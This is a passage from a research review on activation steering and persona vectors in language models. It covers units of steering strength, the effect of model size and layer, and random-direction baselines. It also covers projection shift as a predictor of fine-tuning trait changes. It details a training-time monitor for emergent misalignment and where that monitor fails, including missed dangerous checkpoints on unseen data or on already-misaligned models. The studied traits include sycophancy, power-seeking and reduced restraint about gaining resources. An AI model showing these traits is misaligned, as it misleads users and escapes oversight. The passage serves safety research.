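Their main test added random perpendicular vectors of length 1, which may be too short to matter. When they added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, the output scores moved 54% to 105% as much as they did under steering, so a typical perpendicular direction clearly affects the output. J also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may still affect another.

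The algebra still implies that two vectors with a low cosine between them can have the same effect, and that a high threshold may reflect an inefficient vector instead of a model that is hard to steer.

### Units

Steering adds α·v to the activation, where α is the coefficient, so the push has length α‖v‖. Papers report its size in three main ways:

- raw coefficient: α
- fraction of the activation norm: c = α‖v‖ / μ
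- standard deviations along the direction: z = α‖v‖ / σ

The norm of an activation is its length, and μ is the average norm at the chosen layer. The value σ is the standard deviation of how far the unsteered activations lie along v.

How far a given coefficient pushes a model depends on the lengths of both the steering vector and the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that the differences between the two examples in each pair are about equally long in every dataset, but the vectors made by averaging them vary widely in length. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and the average is short. A coefficient of 1 therefore pushes further with consistent examples than with inconsistent ones, even in the same model.

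The size of the activations usually matters more. Suppose model X has an average norm of 10 and model Y an average norm of 800. A push of length 8 displaces X's activations by 80% of their norm and Y's by 1%. X will probably produce gibberish, while Y's output may not change at all. Real models can differ this much, as norms span about an 80-fold range across four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

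Using a fraction of the norm should correct for this, because later layers get the activations after a normalisation step that divides out their overall size. A push of 1% of the norm is therefore a small change to what those layers receive. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) adds some evidence. Its classifiers detected concepts about as well from activations rescaled to equal length as from the originals, but barely beat chance when given only the norm. The information seems to be in the direction, so dividing out the length loses little.

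Papers define the norm unit differently. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each push by the activation norm of the token it is applied to, whereas *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) uses the average norm of each layer. The choice matters more for Gemma models, whose norms vary much more from prompt to prompt than those of Llama or Qwen models. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues against using the norm as the unit. In its model, activations had norms of about 244 to 391, but the difference between fearful and neutral examples had a length of only 33 to 59, so a push of one full norm would have been about seven times as long as that difference.

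Equal fractions of the norm may also have different effects in different models. Sadeghi and Becker set their reference push at 10% of the norm in Llama and Qwen but only 1% in Gemma. Within a class of texts, the average variance per activation entry was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, which makes Gemma's standard deviation several hundred times larger.

Standard deviations measure the push against the model's own variation along the vector. They can rank models differently from norm units, as models X and Y show once they have thresholds:

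| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation norm | 10 | 800 |
| Standard deviation along the flattery vector | 1 | 20 |
| Push needed for half of replies to flatter | 2 | 80 |
| The same push as a fraction of the norm | 20% | 10% |
| The same push in standard deviations | 2 | 4 |

Y is easier to steer if we measure the push as a fraction of the activation's norm, and X is easier if we measure it in standard deviations. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The norm fraction compares the size of the push with everything else in the activation. Standard deviations measure how far the push takes the model beyond where its own replies usually fall.

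Measuring the threshold in standard deviations brings it closer to propensity. Suppose a reply is flattering exactly when its activation passes a fixed point along the vector, and unsteered activations are normally distributed. X would then flatter in about 2.3% of its unsteered replies and Y in about 0.003%, because their thresholds are two and four standard deviations above the mean. In this idealised case, the threshold in standard deviations is the baseline rate in another form. Real activations also vary along the vector for reasons unrelated to flattery, such as the topic of the conversation. A model that discusses a wider range of topics would have a larger σ and so a lower threshold, though it might flatter no more often.

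A researcher can also measure a push by how much it disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the next token with and without steering. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give an approximation for small pushes:

κ ≈ ½ · α² · vᵀFv

Here κ is the KL divergence and F is a matrix that describes how much movement in each direction changes the predictions. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of vᵀFv, and so disturb the model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjust α for each vector until κ is about 0.1 on neutral prompts. Sadeghi and Becker do something similar, but warn that equal disturbance on neutral text does not guarantee equal disturbance on the task.

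### Model size

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how much these choices can matter. They audited 17 open models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they built vectors for concepts such as Paris by averaging activations over sentences about the concept and subtracting the average for neutral sentences. They then steered the model on neutral prompts and measured how much the probability of words for the concept rose relative to words for a paired concept, such as Tokyo.

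The first version was deliberately uncalibrated. It used raw vectors, one coefficient, one layer and the probability of the first target token. In the Qwen3 family, steerability rose at every step from 0.6B to 14B, but this was weak evidence of an ability that emerges with scale because some models had received more than twice the push of others. The raw push displaced from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size.

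In the corrected version, Wu and colleagues set the push as a fraction of the norm. They used some of the 24 concepts to choose the layer and strength, then measured the effect on the rest. Steering still worked at every model size, but the trend with size was no longer significant. The effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

This interval does not exclude a moderate rise. Model size doubles about 4.5 times between 0.6B and 14B, so a slope of +0.73 per doubling would add about 3.3 to an effect that averages 12. Wu and colleagues describe their result as an underpowered null and estimate that excluding a slope of +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

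The uncertainty about model size in general is even greater, because the interval comes from resampling concepts and treats the five models as fixed. Their average effects, from smallest model to largest, were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression on these five numbers gives almost the same slope, with an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3, so these five separately trained models provide very little evidence about the effect of scale.

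Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent rise occurred only when raw units, the first-token measure, and the fixed layer and strength were combined. When the outcome was the comparison between paired concepts, even raw units at a fixed layer gave no significant trend (+0.22, from −0.02 to +0.62), so the audit does not show that raw units alone produced the rise.

The audit is also limited because it steers concepts, not character traits. Making "Eiffel" more probable is a much simpler change than making a model agree with a user's bad plan. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom and 20.4 for objects, so traits might well respond less than either. The effect also seems to depend more on model family than on size. It was 29.4 in Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 6.9 in the similarly sized Qwen3-4B.

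Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering weakened with size. They steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models toward and away from refusal on multiple-choice questions, trying every layer. They summarised the peak effect y as a function of x, the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

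This gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so almost all of the fall is between 7B and 13B. The formula has three adjustable numbers and the study has three models, so a close fit is no evidence for an exponential law. Ali and colleagues also scaled their vectors to the average length of the differences between examples, not to the activations, so the push may have been a smaller fraction of the activation norm in the larger models. Limited headroom may also have affected the results. Steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at every size, and Ali and colleagues suggest this is because chat training had already pushed the models most of the way toward refusing.

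Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, measured how often Llama 3 8B and 70B gave answers that matched a behaviour across a range of steering strengths, and averaged the curves over behaviours such as honesty and power seeking. Matching answers became more common as the raw strength rose to about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model. Both curves peaked at the same height, and the 70B curve looked like the 8B curve stretched horizontally.

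A stretched curve might also explain the Llama 2 result. If the 70B model's curve is three times as wide as the smaller model's, a push of 1 has only about a third of the effect on the 70B model, and steering will seem to weaken with size when tested at a single strength. This is only a possibility, because the two studies use different models, behaviours and vector scaling. Hao and colleagues' curves also come from multiple-choice questions like those used to build the vectors. On 540 more realistic questions, steering had no obvious effect on either model's behaviour.

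### Layer

The same layer number can fall at different relative depths in two models. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B along refusal-related directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features. They looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20, no coefficient in the tested range was enough for 12% of the features in the 2B model, compared with 3% in the 9B model. They describe the 9B model as dramatically more steerable.

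But layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B model. At similar depths (85% and 86%), the failure rate was 27% in the 2B model and 46% in the 9B model, so the smaller model looks easier to steer. Khan and colleagues used raw coefficients throughout, so neither ranking is reliable. The comparison also has to include the failures, because dropping them would reverse the conclusion at layer 20. Among features that reached the target there, the average coefficient was lower in the 2B model (3.39 against 4.25).

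Matching by relative depth does not fully solve the problem, because the best depth for steering varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, selected layers for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Steering all four at 45% depth would have put Qwen at a disadvantage. The best depth also depends on the task. Ali and colleagues got their strongest refusal steering at about 40% depth, whereas Wu and colleagues' procedure always selected 80% for concepts, the deepest option it had.

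The alternative is to choose the best layer separately for each model, using items that are left out of the final comparison. Raj first tested every layer with a weak push in both directions, then tested a wider range of strengths at nine layers around the best one. Raj then fixed the layer and strength and measured the effect on new items. Measuring it on the same items would inflate the result, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually a lucky one, and searching 80 layers gives more chances for luck than searching 32. In Raj's study the average effect barely changed, from 0.125 on the items used for selection to 0.124 on the new ones.

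A hand-picked layer and strength can make larger models look much harder to steer than they are. When Wu and colleagues fixed the layer at two thirds of the model's depth and the push at one full norm, the share of concepts that passed their checks was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 across the five Qwen3 sizes. When they chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75.

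### Random directions

A model may change its behaviour when pushed in almost any direction, so each model needs its own matched random directions as a baseline. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and compared the effect with that of 320 random directions that disturbed the model equally on neutral text. The random directions had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, and 5% of them had more than half of it. A second model with the same total effect but no response to random directions would be more sensitive to the vector itself, but the raw totals would not show this difference.

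Raj's random directions had almost no effect on average (0.001, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors). The two results may be compatible, because Raj averaged over steering toward and away from each behaviour, which would have cancelled out any general drift toward one answer. Luo and colleagues looked at one behaviour in one direction.

Some models respond hardly more strongly to a learned direction than to a random one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the results for a learned direction in Olmo3-32B Think closely tracked those for a random direction. A threshold measured in such a model would not be evidence about the trait.

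A stricter control rebuilds the vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative answers in some pairs. The swapping is meant to remove the trait and keep everything else, but it often leaves much of the original contrast in place. Luo and colleagues found that about a quarter of such vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. If the real vector and the control have similar effects, that does not show that the real vector is unspecific, since the control may contain the trait too.

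### Equal coherence

Researchers can also avoid choosing a unit by steering each model until its output degrades to a set level, then comparing how strongly the trait shows at that point. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses a binary search to find the coefficient that brings coherence to a target value, then estimates the trait score there by interpolation. The paper compares steering methods this way, but the same procedure works for comparing models.

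Raj applies a similar rule to ability, choosing the strength that changes behaviour most while lowering scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. With a limit of 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction allowed no steering, and only 9 of the other 24 kept both their effect and their test scores on new items. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 kept both.

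A steered model can stay within the limit on one set of tests and still get worse at others. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that Raj had left out of the rule, fell by 10 points on average. Two models that match on coherence may therefore differ in how badly steering has damaged them.

Pushing each model to equal coherence also makes the comparison depend on how strong a push each model tolerates. Coherence fell much faster in Hao and colleagues' 8B model than in their 70B model, so the larger model would get a larger push under this rule. It could then show more of the trait than the 8B model, even though it is harder to move with any given raw push. This measure might suit someone worried about an attacker who can edit activations, because the attacker also needs output that makes sense. It is less suitable for measuring propensity, because a model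 can stay coherent under a strong push without being inclined to flatter.

### When normalising removes a real difference

Normalising can also remove a real difference in how easily models can be steered. For example, using a unit three times as large for Llama 3 70B would put its curve on top of the 8B curve. If the larger model just has larger activations, this would correct a measurement error. But its later layers might instead be better at absorbing a disturbance, as Ali and colleagues suggest when they say that more computation may drown out the steering vector. The larger model would then really be harder to steer, and the new unit would hide that. The original curves can't show which explanation is right, because they would look the same in both cases.

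The risk is greatest when the unit depends on the trait. At the extreme, a researcher could define one unit as the push that makes half of replies flattering, and every model would have a threshold of 1. Norms and disturbance on neutral text are safer because researchers can measure them without looking at flattery. Standard deviations along the flattery vector are somewhere in between. If training makes a model's tone more uniform, the standard deviation shrinks, so the threshold measured in standard deviations rises even if the push needed has not changed. That rise is an error unless the researcher wants the measure to reflect the new uniformity.

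No unit is right for every purpose, because models outside the laboratory are not pushed by steering vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic moved its activations a long way at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same push at every token. Even a perfectly calibrated steering threshold is therefore only indirect evidence of when a model would flatter unprompted. A ranking that holds in norm units, in standard deviations and at equal disturbance is better evidence than one that holds on only one of these measures.

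Dividing one threshold by another within the same model avoids much of the problem. Suppose model X needs a push of 2 to flatter and typically needs a push of 4 to take on an unrelated trait, while model Y needs 80 for both. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, and they stay the same whether the researcher measures pushes in raw length or as a fraction of the norm. X is easier to push toward flattery than toward a typical unrelated trait, while Y shows no difference. However, the ratio cancels out anything that affects all traits equally. If Y's developers had trained it to hold its character under every kind of pressure, all of its thresholds would rise together and the ratio would not change.

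## Predicting trait changes after fine-tuning

Much of the reputation of persona vectors as predictors comes from a result that did not depend on steerability. As *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a strong positive correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's vector and how strongly the model expressed that trait afterwards. They also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training.

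Beckmann and Butlin report that the 2025 work extracted vectors for seven traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour as supplementary cases. The traits tended to shift together during fine-tuning, so movement along the "evil" vector did not measure evil alone.

### Projection shift

The predictor in that correlation was the projection shift, which is how far training has moved a model's average activations along the vector:

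projection shift = (h̄₁ − h̄₀) · v / ‖v‖

Here h̄₀ is the average activation before fine-tuning, h̄₁ is the average afterwards on the same prompts, and v is the persona vector. The researcher runs both models without adding anything to their activations, then compares the averages.

The 2025 work used steering differently, as a causal check. Fine-tuning might have changed behaviour in some other way and moved the activations along the vector only as a by-product. Adding the vector induced the behaviour and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour, so movement along the vector can cause the change. But this does not show that models which respond more to steering are more inclined to the trait.

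The straight-line model of steering makes the gap clear. Suppose fine-tuning does nothing except move activations along the vector, which is a simplification, so that a shift of d has the same effect as steering with strength d. The log-odds of the behaviour are then a + b · d. Take two invented models that both have a = −4, with b = 10 for model A and b = 5 for model B, and fine-tune each of them on three datasets:

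| Projection shift (fraction of activation norm) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before fine-tuning) | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 7.6% |

Within each model, projection shift ranks the fine-tunes perfectly by trait change. Yet model A is twice as sensitive to steering as model B, even though the two were equally inclined to the behaviour before fine-tuning. A correlation across fine-tunes of one model comes from differences in projection shift (d), while steering sensitivity (b) stays roughly fixed. The correlation would therefore be just as strong if b were unrelated to propensity.

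### Projecting the training data

Data projection is meant to predict the trait shift from the training data. Before fine-tuning, a researcher runs the training examples through the model, projects its activations onto the persona vector, and compares the average projection with that of a reference dataset. If the answers in the training data project far toward flattery, fine-tuning the model to imitate them will probably make it more flattering.

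Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this on data that is false but harmless. They created wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. Projection shift also grew with wrongness, most for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. These three traits were already visible in the data projections before training.

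Data projection's apparent success so far might come from tracking only wrongness, since wrongness and misalignment rose together. A second experiment separated the two. For each of 12 recent events, the researchers built two datasets that taught the same false outcome. To generate the answers for one, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never acknowledge it. For the other, they gave a model a coherent story in which the false outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training. The first kind of dataset produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, but the two kinds had similar projections on all eight persona vectors, with overlapping confidence intervals.

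Data projection therefore detected falsehood but did not indicate how much damage it would do. It still gave more warning than the content filters, which flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset. A truthfulness probe applied after training was more informative. The researchers used it to estimate how far each fine-tuned model still represented the true outcome as true. Among models trained on the first kind of dataset, those that did so more strongly tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 after excluding one exceptional fact, about Pluto. This correlation covers only 11 facts in one model, but it suggests that some of what predicts misalignment can be measured only after training.

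Other methods forecast from the data without using persona vectors. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given misbehaviour. In the paper's best method, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it pushes toward misbehaviour. A small statistical model then combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour emerges in general and how often the target model already shows it. The forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.801. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour significantly increased gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

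By itself, the target model's rate before fine-tuning predicted trait changes slightly worse than guessing (AUROC 0.410), and the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. This may be partly because models with high initial rates of misbehavior have limited room to get worse. The baseline rate can be the best evidence of how a model behaves now without being much help in predicting which model will get worse with training. If steerability turned out to predict which model will get worse, it would be useful, but as evidence of susceptibility rather than propensity.

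Some forecasts use the model's internals. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) averages the model's representations of a candidate dataset and adds the result to the untrained model's activations, which is close to steering with the dataset itself. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that the first training step predicted which test prompts would later move furthest toward misaligned answers, although harmless training data also moved them.

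### Monitoring seven traits during training

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of projection shift. The researchers wanted a monitor that took little enough compute to run on every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run, so that developers would need the compute-intensive behavioural tests only when it flagged a checkpoint.

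The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and covered seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each trait had five system prompts that embodied it and five that contradicted it, and each prompt was paired with 30 questions. This gave 150 activations for each of the two sets of prompts, and the trait direction is the difference between the two sets' averages, scaled to length 1. Each activation was taken at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything, whereas the usual persona-vector method averages over the tokens of an answer.

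Steering entered only when they chose the layer. They steered each model at several depths, and picked a layer where the trait changed a lot and the output stayed coherent. After that they never steered again. At each checkpoint k they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations, and computed the drift along each trait direction d:

drift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d / ‖h̄₀‖

This is the projection shift divided by the norm of the original model's average activation. The division puts the four models on a common scale, even though their activation norms differ by up to about 80-fold.

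The researchers fine-tuned every model three times on each of seven datasets, using LoRA and 1,000 examples per run. They used four datasets to calibrate the monitor: insecure code, a mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests, bad medical advice, and ordinary maths problems. They tested it on the other three: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The test set contained 468 checkpoints, 13 from each of 36 runs.

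To determine which checkpoints had actually become misaligned, GPT-4o judged each one's answers to 72 open-ended questions. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scoreable answers were misaligned, which means at least 5 answers if all 72 were scoreable. One answer could therefore change the label of a checkpoint near the threshold. Most were not near it, and when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the final checkpoints of the 36 runs instead, all 36 labels stayed the same. In total, 217 of the 468 checkpoints counted as dangerous.

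The monitor is a regression, fitted separately for each model, that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. It raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the 2025 "evil" persona vector in each model and fitted the same kinds of regression to the drift along that one direction.

| Input to the monitor | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
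|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven directions | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven directions | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| "Evil" vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| "Evil" vector | Gradient boosting | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| Size of the whole activation change | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |

The seven-direction monitor (first row) missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms, while the "evil" vector (fourth row) missed 8 and raised 64. A developer using the "evil" vector would catch nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but would also run the expensive tests on a quarter of the safe ones.

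However, these two rows use different regressions. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum, while a random forest averages many decision trees and can capture curved relationships and interactions. With ridge regression for both, the seven directions had no clear advantage and missed more dangerous checkpoints than the "evil" vector did. So the gain comes from combining several directions with a more flexible regression. The choice of random forest also mattered, since gradient boosting did about as well in calibration but raised nearly six times as many false alarms on the test data.

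The monitor may also not need seven directions. Honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, and honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together reproduced every decision of the full set. The "evil" vector also differed from the trait directions in that it was extracted from the tokens of answers and tracked over 20 prompts instead of 115. The content of the directions does matter, though, because seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random ones missed 43.9%.

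The low error rates depend heavily on the calibration data. All the dangerous test checkpoints came from datasets of bad advice, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left out the medical dataset and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of its dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. In another test, the monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints even without any advice datasets in the calibration data, which still included a dataset that endorses reckless sports. When they removed the sports data too, it missed 68%. The calibration data for Qwen and Gemma then contained no dangerous checkpoints for fitting the regressions.

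### Benign training also moves a model

A model can drift far without becoming misaligned. To measure this directly, Nghiem and colleagues used the sports dataset, in which every answer is a story that endorses reckless behaviour. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts, then fine-tuned each model three times on 1,000 reckless stories and three times on the 1,000 matching safe ones. The two sets of runs differed only in the content of the answers. The table gives the approximate length of the seven-trait drift at the end of training, as a fraction of the activation norm, and the share of misaligned answers.

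| Model | Drift, harmful data | Misaligned, harmful data | Drift, benign data | Misaligned, benign data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 26.4% | 0.08 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 22.2% | 0.41 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 21.7% | 0.12 | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 7.4% | 0.18 | 0.5% |

Within each model, harmful data caused more drift than benign data. But in Llama, benign training caused 72% as much drift as harmful training without causing misalignment. An alarm based only on the amount of drift would need a different threshold for each model, and in Llama the margin for error would be small.

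The monitor still worked because it used the pattern of change across the traits as well as the amount. For Llama, it predicted only 21% as much misalignment after benign training as after harmful training. Across all 312 checkpoints in this experiment, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed 4 of the 8 dangerous checkpoints.

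The pattern of trait changes matters in the main test data too. Among calibration runs, a single axis, toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how the seven traits moved. Two Llama runs ended at nearly the same distance along this axis, about 0.49, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%.

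These findings weaken the simplest interpretation of the 2025 correlation. A large projection shift shows that training changed the model in a way that is sometimes dangerous, but whether it was dangerous in a particular case depends on what else training changed.

### Timing

The monitor usually did not raise an alarm before behaviour changed, which is when an alarm would be most useful. The model became dangerous in 24 of the 36 test runs. The first alarm came before that point in 4 of those runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, which is effectively zero because the checkpoints were 10 steps apart. The longest average lead was 10 steps, or one checkpoint, for Llama on risky financial advice.

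All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were early rather than baseless. Even so, projection shift here works as a low-compute substitute for a behavioural test of the current checkpoint. It is not evidence that a tendency builds up inside the model for long before it shows in behaviour.

### Transfer to other models and training runs

Nghiem and colleagues also applied the monitor, without adjusting it, to two larger models, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 14B. On Phi-4, none of the regressions missed a dangerous checkpoint, and false alarm rates ranged from 7.4% to 14.7%. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, gradient boosting missed 94.5%, and ridge regression missed 34.5%.

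Part of the failure was that the random forest's scores for Qwen checkpoints were all below the 6% alarm level, although it usually scored dangerous checkpoints higher than safe ones (an AUROC of 0.83). Even the best alarm level, chosen in hindsight, would have missed 38% of the dangerous checkpoints. Refitting the regression on Qwen 14B's own calibration runs brought the misses down to 16.4%, with no false alarms. But refitting requires fine-tuning the new model on harmful data several times and measuring its behaviour at each checkpoint, which is much of the work the monitor is meant to avoid.

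The failure occurred within a model family represented in the calibration set, whose four models included Qwen 2.5 7B but no Phi model. Sharing a family with a calibration model therefore did not indicate whether the same drift corresponded to the same trait change.

Changes to the training recipe caused smaller problems:

- When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Drift levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA.
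- In longer runs, harmless training slowly accumulated drift. An alarm based only on the main axis went off at about 69% of the checkpoints of a benign run. A version that also took account of the number of training steps, with a long benign run in its calibration data, missed nothing and raised few false alarms.

The monitor failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. The original version never flagged a checkpoint at any threshold. After recalibration, it flagged every safe checkpoint as well as the dangerous ones at thresholds up to 15%. Raising the threshold to 22% also changed the definition of "dangerous" to more than 22% misaligned answers. At that threshold, the monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones.

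This is because the drift measures change since the start of a run, so it always starts at zero, however the model behaves at that point. A model that starts out misaligned can stay misaligned with zero drift.

### When reasoning changes the behaviour

A projection shift can also be real even when a model's answers show no change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment that used the same monitoring code. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B were fine-tuned on 6,000 answers to medical questions, a varying share of which were subtly harmful. The models were then tested on, among other things, whether they turned down chances to gain resources or influence they did not need for their task.

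In both models, the internal readings moved steadily as the share of harmful answers grew. Llama's behaviour moved with them, and at a 75% harmful share it declined such chances 19 percentage points less often than after training on correct answers only. Qwen3.5, which normally reasons before it answers, declined them only 1.2 points less often, which was within the noise. Its behaviour did not clearly change until the share reached 90%. But with reasoning switched off, the same weights showed a drop of 30 points at a 75% share.

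The internal readings came from Qwen with its reasoning off, so it makes sense that they matched its behaviour in that mode. It is not known whether readings taken during reasoning would have matched its behaviour with reasoning on. The same projection shift accompanied very different changes in behaviour in the two modes. Someone relying on it would have overestimated the change if they deployed Qwen with reasoning on, but would have been right to worry if they turned reasoning off to save money.

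### Comparing checkpoints and comparing models

Projection shift works best for comparing checkpoints of one model under one training recipe. The vectors, the unit and the starting point stay the same, and the model's sensitivity to a given shift probably changes little. If a new checkpoint shifts in the same way as earlier dangerous ones, researchers have good reason to test its behaviour.

These advantages disappear in comparisons between models, even after dividing by the activation norm. In the sports experiment, Llama drifted further on benign data (0.41) than any of the other three models did on harmful data. Mistral drifted least of the four on harmful data but gave the most misaligned answers, so ranking the models by drift would have wrongly put it last.

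The traits that best detect misalignment also differ between models. Nghiem and colleagues looked for the best three in calibration, and the sets for Llama, Mistral and Qwen had no trait in common. The set of harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness looked the most reliable across models in calibration but missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint in the test. A drift of 0.1 along the harmlessness direction can therefore strongly suggest misalignment in one model and be nearly irrelevant in another.

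Steerability was no better at ranking these models. The reckless stories misaligned Mistral most, but it was the only one of the four that hardly responded to steering in the tests the researchers used to choose layers. Its score was barely above what it would have been if steering had no effect. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the tests covered all seven traits at once, with Gemma steered half as strongly as the others.

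Even a perfectly calibrated shift would not show how often a model displayed the trait before fine-tuning. Suppose two models are equally sensitive, with b = 10. One starts with a 20% rate of flattery and shifts by 0.1, while the other starts at 1% and shifts by 0.3. The first ends at about 40% and the second at about 17%, so the first is still more than twice as likely to flatter even though the second shifted more.

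## Whether ease of steering matches ease of fine-tuning

Steerability could be useful even if it didn't indicate how a model behaves now. If models that are easy to steer into misalignment are also easy to fine-tune into it, developers could identify vulnerable models from a few hundred steered replies instead of a series of harmful fine-tunes. Two studies from 2026 measured the effects of both steering and fine-tuning in several models, though neither was designed to test whether the two are related.

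### The argument from shared directions

Steering and fine-tuning both work by changing a model's activations. A typical step inside a layer computes Wh + k, where h is the incoming activation, W is a matrix of weights and k is a fixed vector called the bias. In Xu and colleagues' account, steering adds a vector v to k, LoRA adds a low-rank correction ΔW to W, and ordinary fine-tuning can change both W and k. Steering therefore changes the output by v, and LoRA changes it by ΔW·h. The main difference is that v is the same for every input, while ΔW·h depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) removes this difference by defining steering more broadly, so that the added vector can also depend on the input.

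A model that is easy to steer toward misalignment may also be easy to fine-tune toward it. If a small push to the model's activations along some direction makes it misaligned, a small change to the weights that produces the same push should do so too. Gradient descent might well find that change, because it takes small steps from the starting weights. A model that barely responds to any such push would need bigger changes to its weights.

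However, training might not take that path. Fine-tuning on insecure code adjusts the weights to make such code more probable, and it moves the model toward an "evil" persona only if that helps. In the straight-line model, steering estimates the sensitivity b, but the projection shift d depends on the data and the training method as well as the model. If d varies a lot, a model with a high b may still be hard to corrupt.

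### Early experiments

In 2025, researchers caused emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by applying LoRA to a single layer. They averaged the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at that layer, then steered the original model with the resulting vector. This only partly reproduced the misaligned answers. To match the fine-tuned model's misalignment, they had to steer so strongly that the steered model became less coherent than the fine-tuned one. They also had to multiply the vector by 20 to 150, depending on the layer, so the average difference left out much of what training had changed.

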